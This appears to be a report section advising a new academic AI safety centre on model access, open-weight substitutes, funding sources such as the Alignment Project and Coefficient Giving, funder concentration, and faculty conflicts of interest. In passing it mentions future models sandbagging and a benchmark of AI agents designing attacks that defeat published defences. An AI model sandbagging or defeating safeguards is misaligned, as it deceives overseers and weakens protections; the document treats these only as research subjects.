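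On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the policy, so companies could again share models with UK AISI before release without going against its wishes. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) took this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called it a big win for Britain. Both articles rely on the Telegraph's account. The reversal does not require companies to share their models.

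### What this means for universities

An order based on nationality would be very disruptive for a university laboratory, because many AI research groups in the United States include doctoral students from abroad. If Anthropic had kept Fable running for Americans, a professor could have kept using it only by removing those students from the project and keeping the model's outputs away from them. At a British or Canadian university, almost the whole team would have lost access. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so work on older Claude models could continue. But a study of the newest model that began on release day had at most three days to collect data.

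Universities also have much less bargaining power than UK AISI. The institute has received £360 million in public money, according to The Star, and ministers can raise its case in Washington. It still did not get early access to several models in one month. A typical university centre has a few professors and some students, without ministers to make its case, so its main programme should not depend on early access.

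Access also depends on a university's location. Anthropic's explanation for Mythos 5.1 suggests that an American university might have had some chance of getting access to the model, while a British one had none. A centre outside the United States could ask an American partner to run tests for it, but the partner might be unable to share the detailed results with foreign colleagues.

Working through a government institute can help a university get access, because developers already know the institute and have agreed procedures with it. But it also adds another body that can stop publication. According to the Center for AI Safety, American officials reportedly told the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. A university that tests models through such a body needs a written right to publish, with exceptions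 only for details that would help an attacker.

Universities can offer developers the expertise of doctors, child psychologists and specialists in minor languages. Few companies employ enough of these people to test every use of their models. Several universities could also negotiate together for one standard access agreement. A developer would attract more attention by refusing the whole group than by ignoring one professor's request.

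### Company credits and who controls them

Developers often give researchers API credits, either directly or through a programme such as NAIRR. Credits cover the cost of testing but don't give researchers any deeper access to the model. In 2026, Anthropic gave the University of Toronto $1 million in credits, which the Data Sciences Institute's *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits* describes as a gift to support research across disciplines. The gift would pay for about 500,000 runs at just under $2 each, the average in Kapoor and Stroebl's tests. At $300 each, it would pay for about 3,300 runs, enough for eleven of the 300-run tests for rare misbehaviour.

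Toronto's selection method is a good model because the university runs the competition and its own scientific panel, rather than Anthropic, chooses the projects. But the credits work only on Claude, so a team that wants to compare it with rival models must find other funding to use them. According to the announcement, awards will go to "safe, high quality and impactful research", but it includes no terms on publication. A safety team should ask before applying whether Anthropic's usual terms of service apply, because the credits are of little use for red-teaming if a successful test can lead to suspension.

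A much larger gift will go to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026. According to the government's own text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* describes all of this simply as up to £200 million in model credits.

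The government is adding £100 million, so the two companies could account for two-thirds of the laboratory's announced resources. Their credits are harder to value than cash because the face value is what a customer would pay for the service, which may cost the company much less to provide. The laboratory also cannot spend credits on salaries or on a rival's model.

The laboratory will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee that includes academics. It will work with universities, but its main purpose is to use AI to detect disease and develop vaccines and treatments, not to test its donors' models for dangerous abilities. The government's text does not explain who will allocate the credits, or whether the companies can review findings before publication. TVN24's Polish news report *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* also notes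 that nobody had announced the conditions for using the credits. A university asked to join should settle publication rights first, particularly for work that might show a donor's model helping someone make a pathogen.

UK AISI's Alignment Project is closer to what a safety centre needs. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reports that the project started in July 2025 with £15 million and offers academic and non-profit teams grants of up to £1 million, plus compute from Amazon and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese says that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. The companies' contributions pass through a public programme with an expert advisory board, which puts some distance between researchers and donors, and a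 team would keep its grant if Anthropic withdrew its compute.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

A centre can avoid most of these problems by studying open-weight models, whose safeguards it can also remove. These models are behind closed ones: the AI Security Institute reports on its website that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

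If this gap persisted, an open model with the cyber skills of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026, and one matching Fable 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. Many university research projects take longer than seven months from first idea to publication, so a team that starts with an open model may lose little by not having access to the closed one.

The four-month estimate covers only cyber tasks, and open models may lag further behind in other abilities. It is also an average, and frontier models improve unevenly. The institute described Mythos Preview as a significant leap over earlier models, and open developers might take longer than usual to match it. Even four months is a long time if the purpose is to warn people, since a dangerous ability can do harm well before an open model has it.

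The largest open models may not fit on a university's machines. The memory needed just to hold a model is roughly:

Memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 700 billion parameters stored at one byte each needs about 700 gigabytes of memory. Four A100s with 80 gigabytes each have a total of 320, so the typical academic in the 2024 survey could not load it. They would have to use a smaller model, which is further behind the frontier, or run the large one on shared machines.

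An open model is no substitute for a closed one if the question concerns a particular company's product. Tests on DeepSeek V4-Pro cannot show whether Anthropic's filters work, whether ChatGPT encourages dependence or whether the next GPT model will sandbag. But open models are often better than closed ones for studying how models in general come to misbehave and how to detect it, because researchers can examine their weights and internal activations.

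A centre can develop its test on an open model and then repeat it through a closed model's API. It should save each of the closed model's outputs as it is produced, along with the date, version and settings, since the model may no longer be available when a reviewer asks for another run. If the developer cuts off access halfway, the centre will still have a complete study of the open model and some evidence about the closed one.

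## Funding an academic safety centre

Donated GPUs and API credits do not pay salaries, so a centre also needs cash. In 2016, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected his planned Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) to spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. Few universities would pay that much from their own funds for a new subject, so most of the money has to come from public agencies, foundations, companies or an endowment.

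### Who pays, and for how long

Public research agencies usually choose projects by peer review. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), a programme officer sends each proposal to outside experts, usually three to ten, and NSF staff then decide whether to fund it. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), an NSF call for safety proposals, offered up to $800,000 for up to three years or up to $1.5 million for up to four, long enough to support most of a doctorate. An agency influences research mainly through the subjects on which it invites proposals, but it can also cancel grants, as NSF did from April 2025.

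Newer public money may come in larger amounts for shorter periods. Granted AI, a grant-writing company, describes a plan by NSF and the military research agency DARPA, called AI Forge, to give universities about $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to one year. The programme would cover subjects such as interpretability and control, and universities would have to share the resulting intellectual property as open source. That condition suits a centre that wants to publish, but a centre could not safely hire a doctoral student on a one-year grant.

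Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety among foundations. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. These totals include non-profits and other recipients, so they do not show how much universities received. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which compiles its figures from the foundation's public grants, cautions that there are also non-public grants, whose total its author does not know.

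The foundation's staff choose what to fund. For Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which planned to spend about $40 million over five months in 2025, they drew up the list of research areas with their technical advisers and then invited applications. Few people make these decisions. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of the staff, predicts that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Its writer has a reason to make the job sound important, but even the lower figure exceeds the budget of NSF's safety programme. If a centre's grantmaker leaves or loses interest, there may be nobody else at the foundation who knows the centre's work.

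Companies give money through gifts, joint programmes and consortia. Through its NextGenAI consortium, for example, OpenAI gives universities and other research institutions grants, compute and API access. Before joining a consortium, a centre should ask who picks the projects, whether the cash is separate from the compute and API credits, and whether a member can be dropped for publishing an unwelcome finding.

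An endowment is a sum that a university invests so that it can spend the returns indefinitely. At a spending rate of 4 per cent a year, a centre that spends $5 million a year would need:

$5 million ÷ 0.04 = $125 million

Such a gift is rare, but a smaller endowment can protect the work most likely to offend a funder. At the same rate, $5 million would yield $200,000 a year, roughly enough for one researcher and some equipment. The donor can still restrict the research topic in the terms of the gift, and the university usually controls the investments.

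| Source | Size of award | Length | Who chooses | What the funder can influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's 2023 safety programme | Up to $1.5 million | Up to four years | NSF staff, after outside review | Subjects, cancellation |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | Four to six months recommended | A selection panel, with extra scoring by some contributors | Subjects, scores, payment by milestone |
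| Coefficient Giving's Berkeley grants | $20,000 to $12 million | Two to five years where stated | Foundation staff | Subjects, choice of professor, renewal |
| Company consortium | Varies | Varies | Depends on the agreement | Potentially subjects, credits and membership |
| Endowment | About 4 per cent of its value a year | Indefinite | The university, within the donor's terms | Terms of the original gift |

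### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project brings most of these funders together. Its funding had grown from £15 million to £27 million by February 2026, when UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded about 7 per cent of all applications, or about 60 per cent of those shortlisted. The successful applicants came from eight countries.

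OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million total, about a fifth. Its contribution was nearly half of the £12 million added in February 2026, but the announcement does not break down the other £6.4 million by contributor. The other companies contributing are Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Public contributors include research funders and AI safety institutes in Britain, Canada and Australia. The rest are philanthropies and investors: Schmidt Sciences (the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy), Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. An earlier announcement, reprinted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), put Amazon's contribution at up to £5 million in cloud credits. If the £27 million includes the full £5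 million of credits, at most £22 million of it is cash.

Selection has two stages. UK AISI's experts, called Research Sponsors, first review short proposals for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. Each shortlisted team then spends about a month improving its proposal with one sponsor. The sponsor cannot sit on the final assessment panel, which reduces the risk that sponsors favour proposals they helped to write. The assessment panel makes recommendations, and a Selection Board Panel decides.

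Contributors can also have a say in which research is funded. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. A company that contributes could therefore give a low score to a proposal to study its own models. The guidance does not explain how much weight the scores carry, and nobody has shown that a company has used its score this way.

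OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not create a new selection process or affect the existing one, and only increased the number of vetted projects that could be funded. The dates support this, since applications closed in September 2025 and UK AISI planned to decide by mid-November, three months before OpenAI's gift was announced. In a later round, though, OpenAI would be a contributor from the start, with the same right to score applications as the other contributors.

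Money from one contributor, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, can be traced to particular projects. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR funded four, all in Canada. This is reasonable for a body with public money, but it means that contributions to the wider project are not all pooled. UK AISI could settle most doubts by publishing which contributor paid for each grant and whether that contributor scored the application.

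A smaller concern is possible conflicts of interest on the advisory board. Of its seven members, five are academics, one leads the non-profit Redwood Research and one works at Google DeepMind. One of the academics, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the first grants. Under the published rules, the Selection Board Panel decides the awards, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that conflicts will be considered from the first quality review. A list of who withdrew from which decisions would make this easier to check.

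### Terms that affect a centre

The Alignment Project is better suited to funding a study at an existing centre than to starting a new centre. UK AISI recommends projects of four to six months, though it can approve longer ones. Grants cover all eligible costs, including salaries and some overheads, but not training or equipment for long-term use. A centre could therefore use a grant to rent GPUs, but probably not to buy the $85,000 machine with four A100s that would let it repeat its main experiments. A doctoral student can lead a project only if the university employs them.

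UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. On a £1 million project lasting six months, the team spends about £167,000 a month, and its university has to cover at least that much until the first payment arrives. A large university can do this easily, but a small one may not be able to. UK AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

The university owns any intellectual property, while the Alignment Project receives a permanent, free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. The licence does not prevent publication, but it could allow a company in the coalition to use the results. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. If the team cannot finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. UK AISI does not negotiate these terms, but its *How to apply* says that other funders in the coalition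 may set different ones, so a centre should read the agreement from the funder that will pay it.

The main weakness is that centres cannot count on another round. In February 2026 *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though it expected to offer other academic grants. A centre that had hired staff in the hope of a second grant would have had to pay them from another source.

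### An earlier design at NSF

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, announced in February 2023, also combined public and private money but gave the private funders less control. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy recorded a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

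NSF ran the peer review and made the awards. The partners could watch the process and read proposals, panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed, but they could not score anything. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. Winning teams had to acknowledge the partners in their publications, and the partners received the annual and final reports.

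The partners influenced the programme before the review began, because NSF based it on goals it shared with them. The call required researchers to provide rigorous evidence that a whole system was safe and excluded work on securing systems against attackers. A foundation can shape a field this way without seeing who applied. It is hard to judge how much the partners shaped this call, since NSF might have written a similar one by itself.

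The first awards went to 11 projects and totalled $10.9 million, or about $1 million each, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. Many concerned robots, self-driving cars or power systems. Only a few, including one at Harvard and one led by UCLA, dealt with text generators such as ChatGPT. Peer reviewers may have been more interested in established engineering problems than in the risks that most concerned Open Philanthropy. If so, Open Philanthropy accepted less control over the subjects in return for more independent selection.

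The NSF rules are the safer model for a programme that studies its own contributors' products. A company can help pay for such a programme without scoring applications. UK AISI could exclude companies from scoring and still let public funders such as CIFAR apply their own criteria.

### How named centres were funded

#### CHAI at Berkeley

CHAI is the clearest case of a centre built on one foundation's money. Open Philanthropy's launch grant in August 2016 was $5,555,550 over five years. That is about $1.1 million a year, or between 56 and 74 per cent of what Russell expected to spend in the first year. Open Philanthropy later added $200,000 over two years for students and postdoctoral researchers. In 2021 it renewed its support with a five-year grant, which it now lists at $11,955,246 after updating the amount in April 2024. The three grants total $17.7 million.

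Russell had other funders in 2016, but their grants were much smaller: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million from Britain's Leverhulme Trust, spread over ten years. He had already committed most of this money or soon would. The EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI up to June 2022 at more than $17.1 million. By then the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy gave 95 per cent of the three funders' total. These figures omit the smaller grants from 2016 and any money from the university, so Open Philanthropy's share of CHAI's total budget was lower.

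CHAI's own account, *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), is much less detailed. It describes the centre as supported by "gifts from independent donors" but gives no names or amounts. The donors may well be independent of AI companies, but a reader cannot tell from that phrase that one of them paid for most of the centre.

Grant records can also understate a funder's role when the money goes through another organisation. Open Philanthropy paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate charity, to support CHAI. Open Philanthropy reports that one grant of $250,000 was for engineers, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes another of $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and compute. Someone who searched only for grants to the University of California would miss both.

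Open Philanthropy lists ten other grants for AI work at Berkeley, worth about $5 million in total. The largest was $2.6 million for computing equipment in Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory, which studies AI safety. If Coefficient Giving left the field, several safety groups at Berkeley could lose funding at once, and CHAI could not rely on those groups for help. The five-year grant from 2021 runs out in 2026, so renewal is a practical question.

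#### Stanford

Stanford's safety work has no comparable single sponsor. Stanford HAI has several kinds of funding but spends it on many subjects besides safety, and safety researchers also raise money separately. For example, the physicist Eva Silverstein and her colleague Surya Ganguli won an Alignment Project grant to make AI training more predictable. Stanford would have to combine records from several departments to show what it spends on safety and who pays. Without those combined records, a long list of funders is weak evidence that each safety group has more than one funder.

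#### ETH Zürich

Open Philanthropy gave ETH Zürich, a Swiss federal university, $130,000 to develop a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can design attacks that defeat published defences. The grant covers one project, and ETH has public money for its professors and buildings. If the foundation withdrew, the university would barely be affected, but work on the benchmark might stop. The withdrawal test should therefore be applied to individual studies as well as to the institution's overall budget.

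#### Canada

CIFAR's four Alignment Project grants went to researchers at the universities of Toronto and Alberta. Each was worth C$165,000 for one year, plus compute and expert support, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000 in cash, and extending all four grants would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so CIFAR's C$1 million commitment may not be enough to extend every project.

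Three of the four researchers already hold chairs under CIFAR's national AI programme, and two are based at Amii, Alberta's AI institute. The chairs give them more security than one-year grants alone would, but also make CIFAR important to both their posts and their projects. CIFAR receives money from the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec and from foundations, individuals and companies. Its announcement does not break down the sources of these four grants.

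In one of the projects, Bei Jiang at Alberta is adapting statistical methods for rare events to estimate very small failure rates in language models. Ordinary testing needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. A method that needed fewer runs would save far more than C$165,000 if testers used it widely.

### A worked budget

Suppose a new centre has a cash budget of $5 million a year. It gets 40 per cent from one foundation, 25 per cent from government, 20 per cent from companies and 15 per cent from its university. Economists measure the concentration of a market by adding up the squares of the firms' shares, and the same sum works for funders:

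Concentration = 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.285

Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration:

1 ÷ 0.285 ≈ 3.5

The centre has four sources of funds, but its funding is as concentrated as if it came from three or four equal sources. Suppose companies then add $2.5 million in credits, counted at face value.

| Source | Cash | Share of cash | Cash and credits | Share of total |
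|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $2.00 million | 40% | $2.00 million | 27% |
| Government | $1.25 million | 25% | $1.25 million | 17% |
| Companies | $1.00 million | 20% | $3.50 million | 47% |
| University | $0.75 million | 15% | $0.75 million | 10% |
| Total | $5.00 million | | $7.50 million | |

The companies' share rises from 20 to about 47 per cent. Concentration rises only slightly, to 0.327, equivalent to about 3.1 equal funders, but the largest supporters are now the companies that the centre studies. If the centre valued the credits at half their face value, the companies would provide 36 per cent and concentration would be 0.286, almost the same as before the gift. The index gives the same risk weight to a dollar from a foundation and a dollar from a company under study, so the centre should set a separate limit for companies.

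Cash and credits also pay for different things. If the foundation withdrew from the larger budget, the centre would lose 27 per cent of its total resources but 40 per cent of its cash, and would probably have to dismiss staff. If the companies withdrew, it would lose 47 per cent of its resources but only 20 per cent of its cash, so most staff could stay, although some of their experiments would stop. The centre should calculate concentration separately for cash and credits, because a combined figure hides this difference.

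The concentration figure of 0.285 also depends on treating the companies as one funder. If four companies each gave 5 per cent of the original budget, counting them separately would reduce the figure to 0.255. Separate counting is reasonable for the risk that one company has a bad year, but less so for a study that would embarrass the whole industry, because all four might object.

A company's money can also reach the centre through a government grant. If the centre's entire $1.25 million of government money came from the Alignment Project, and every grant contained the same mix of contributions, about $260,000 of it would come from OpenAI. Counting that money, companies would provide about 25 per cent of the centre's cash. CIFAR's grants show that the mix varies between projects, so the centre would have to ask who paid for its grant.

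The index also does not account for how long each source of funding lasts. A five-year foundation grant gives a centre years to find a replacement, whereas a six-month government grant would need replacing twice a year. The centre should list when each source runs out and avoid having several end together. Its university can also matter more than a 15 per cent share suggests, because it employs the staff and can close the centre, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

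### Whether one foundation sets the agenda

Critics worry that a foundation as large as Open Philanthropy decides what counts as AI safety. Strauss and colleagues suspected that centres such as CHAI had spread concern about catastrophic risk through universities, at the expense of attention to the harms existing products cause. The foundation was open about wanting to build a field. It hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety research part of mainstream AI research, and it expected CHAI to draw more researchers into the field.

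The foundation chose Russell partly because he seemed more focused on the risks that most concerned it than any comparably senior academic it knew of. Because he already shared the foundation's agenda, he could advance it without instructions while publishing whatever he liked. A contract that protects academic freedom cannot prevent a foundation from exerting influence through its choice of whom to fund. Professors with different priorities keep their freedom too, but they have less money and fewer students.

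Open Philanthropy defends the grant as paying for work that others ignored. In 2016 it knew of no other funder likely to give CHAI substantial support in the near future, and Russell did not plan to announce the centre without such support. This is the funder's own account, and it is not quite complete, because Russell had also applied to NSF for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, which was months away, because the competition was stiff. Even if Russell had won the NSF grant, it would have covered at most $1 million a year, well short of the centre's planned spending.

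CHAI's later work is some evidence that the foundation's funding did not limit the centre's researchers to speculating about future disasters. By 2023 they were also studying social media recommendation systems, which already harm people, and had contributed to a brief for the US Supreme Court on the subject. They also demonstrated a simple way to beat Go-playing programs that outperform the best humans.

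The charge is much stronger for particular centres than for universities as a whole. Few of the safety papers checked at the main 2026 conferences had a link to an established safety organisation or funder, so most academics who publish there seem to work without funding from Coefficient Giving. However, acknowledgements and affiliations don't always show every source of support.

The defence has also weakened over time. A centre now has more alternatives than Russell had, because governments and companies fund safety research, but Coefficient Giving's spending has grown even faster. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the whole Alignment Project is worth about $36 million, roughly a tenth of what the foundation committed in August 2026 alone. A foundation with that much money can change which subjects graduate students choose, even if every individual grant is sensible.

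A new centre should still take a foundation's money if it could not exist without it. It can ask for a five-year grant that funds the centre as a whole, without the foundation approving individual projects, and publish the amount and terms. It can use university or public money for at least one line of research that the foundation has declined to support. It should also ask whether the foundation's donors own shares in AI companies, since their money may bring back the conflict of interest that the centre hoped to avoid by refusing company funding.

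## Managing faculty consulting and company appointments

A centre can refuse all company money and still employ people who accept it. A professor may advise a developer one day a week, own its shares or hope to work there next year, and none of this appears in the centre's accounts. Each is a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or career tie that could reasonably seem to affect a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does.

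### How a tie can affect research

| Tie | What it involves | Where it could matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | Paid advice, often by the day | Wording and silence, because the adviser learns secrets and may want more work |
| Research grant | Company money for a project | Choice of question |
| Joint appointment | Jobs at a university and a company at once | Choice of question, and silence if the company must approve papers |
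| Equity | Shares or options in a company | Wording and timing of findings that could lower their value |
| Board seat | A legal duty to the organisation and a view of its confidential plans | Silence |
| Student internship | A few months of paid work during a doctorate | Choice of question and method |
| Expected job | Nothing on paper yet | Any stage, with no record |

A company can influence which questions researchers ask without changing anyone's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it and leaves them alone. Drug companies did this in heart research by funding scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. The funding often made those scientists prominent, and nobody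 had to falsify a result.

The same paper gives an example of how a choice of method can favour a company. In one study of well-being, Meta's researchers used a lenient standard, counting a benefit as statistically significant if its p-value was below 0.1. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that large if there were no real effect.) A later study by Meta and outside academics found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but a correction for testing many outcomes raised it to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect. Such corrections are good practice, but even the corrected result would have counted as significant under the well-being study's standard.

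Companies can also influence how papers are worded. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reports that leaked documents showed Google encouraging its researchers to "strike a positive tone" about its technology. A professor who writes papers with those researchers may have to accept edits that make the tone more positive.

Of the problems that consulting can cause, withheld findings leave the least evidence. A consultant who has signed a confidentiality agreement may know that a safeguard fails but be unable to publish it, and readers of the consultant's other papers would have no way to know that anything was missing.

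Joint appointments can combine all of these effects. For *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Patel, Rexford and colleagues, 2019), four computer scientists, one of them from Microsoft, interviewed senior people in universities, companies and government. They heard that professors had usually consulted for one day a week plus the summer, but that many now spent half their time, or even four days a week, at a company. Some of these arrangements had no end date. Even professors who gave a company one day a week were signing employee contracts with secrecy and non-compete terms.

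Yann LeCun spent 80 per cent of his time at Facebook while he was a professor at New York University, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers in this way. Ben Recht of Berkeley and two colleagues objected that the arrangement harmed students and research, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni suggested an even split of time instead. An even split would give students more of their supervisor's attention, but it would not relax any secrecy clause in the supervisor's company contract.

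Students may have the least choice. In interviews, Patel and colleagues heard of students who complained that they saw little of their supervisor because their own work was not on the company's problems. A student's degree can also depend on company data or computers. Nobody has counted how often these problems occur, and the interviews are seven years old.

### How common company ties are

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which first appeared as a draft in October 2020, is the best-known count of professors' ties to technology companies. It covers computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Abdalla and Abdalla took the names of tenure-track research professors from department websites, then searched their CVs and personal pages for awards and grants from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They also recorded company funding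 during a professor's doctorate or postdoctoral work, and any past job at one of the companies, including internships and consulting. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

Many CVs had too little information to classify, so each result has two percentages, one for only the professors whose ties were known and one for all the professors.

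| Group | Professors | Company award or grant, of those known | Of all | Any past tie, of those known | Of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| AI | 135 | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| AI ethics | 49 | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

The 88 per cent figure is the least reliable, because the numbers for the four universities do not add up to the total. The rows for Stanford and Berkeley appear to repeat those for AI ethics.

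The researchers could not tell whether 16 of the 49 AI ethics professors had received a company award. The true share with an award could therefore be anywhere from 39 per cent, if none of the 16 had one, to 71 per cent, if all of them did. AI ethics professors were also no more likely than AI professors in general to have a company award. The study is poor evidence, then, that companies single out their potential critics for funding.

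The main criticism of the study is that it counted any past tie, so a summer internship 20 years ago weighed as much as a current job. Mohamed Abdalla replied in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that he does not think a doctoral scholarship determines a professor's research questions decades later. He counted old ties to show how many professors had been exposed to the companies' ideas about ethics. This is a fair reason to collect the data, but the 97 per cent figure therefore measures exposure rather than current conflicts of interest. Only one of the 33 AI ethics professors with known histories had no tie at all, so the study cannot compare the work of people with and without ties.

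Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with tobacco companies partly to provoke readers. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, but their counts don't depend on it. According to Williams, one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial".

A newer study avoids the problem of old ties by counting only those from the previous three to five years, the period covered by journals' disclosure rules. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or written papers with their staff.

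About 49 per cent of the articles had an author with a company tie, but only 20 per cent mentioned one anywhere in the text. The researchers found company ties in 42 per cent of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests. Articles with company ties also received about twice as much attention, and Gnewuch and Ruas found a similar pattern in the citations of company-funded AI papers.

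Only 21 per cent of authors had ties to companies, and the top 10 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Almost every author with six or more of these articles had a tie. About a third of the academics who edited the articles also had ties, but none of the published articles disclosed an editor's tie.

About 30 per cent of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named had recent ties too. If anonymous reviewers are similar and each article has two, the chance that at least one has a tie is:

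1 − 0.70² = 0.51

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate from this that about 80 per cent of the articles had an author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. That estimate is much less certain than the 49 per cent figure, because reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't.

Their definition of a tie is broad. Past collaboration was the most common kind, and one paper written with a Microsoft employee would count even if the new article was about Facebook. But the public records are also incomplete. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, public sources had revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which companies had funded those editors. The researchers could not detect shares, board seats or most consulting.

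Articles with company ties were more common in research on why users share misinformation and less common in research on how platforms work. A company would want this pattern, but the study cannot show whether the ties changed what researchers studied or companies chose researchers who already studied those topics.

No equivalent study of AI safety seems to exist. The closest is *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), which covers 58,687 papers on language processing. About 28 per cent had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 the share was more than one in three. The study treats every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but it counts only those printed on the papers, which readers could already see.

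Campaigners have also counted industry ties among academics who advise politicians. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* looked at 22 academics who attended an AI discussion organised by Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, and linked 15 to large technology companies. Some of those links were only to organisations that had received money from a company or its executives. By that standard, almost any professor at a large university would have a tie.

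### What medicine has measured

Counting ties does not show whether they change results. Medical researchers have tested this by comparing studies that companies sponsored with studies that they did not. The standard source is a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines evidence from medical studies, which Bosten and Kleinberg cite as a warning for AI. In that review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers that had compared sponsored and other studies of drugs and medical devices. They used a risk ratio:

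Risk ratio = share of sponsored studies favouring the product ÷ share of other studies favouring it

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to have favourable results, and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with the studies' own results, which suggests that sponsorship affects wording as well as data.

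Careless work does not seem to explain the gap. On standard checks, such as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, sponsored studies did about as well as the others, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient received. The gap may come from choices these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or leaving an unfavorable result unpublished.

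These ratios cannot be directly applied to AI. A drug company almost always wants its drug to look safe and effective. An AI developer may want its model to look safe, but it may also gain if researchers call the model dangerously capable, because this advertises its power and could encourage rules that burden smaller rivals. A reviewer would have to decide which result the company preferred before calling any result favourable. Medical trials also share common designs and public registries, while AI safety studies differ so much that it is hard to find two on the same question. The size of the effect varies even outside AI. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

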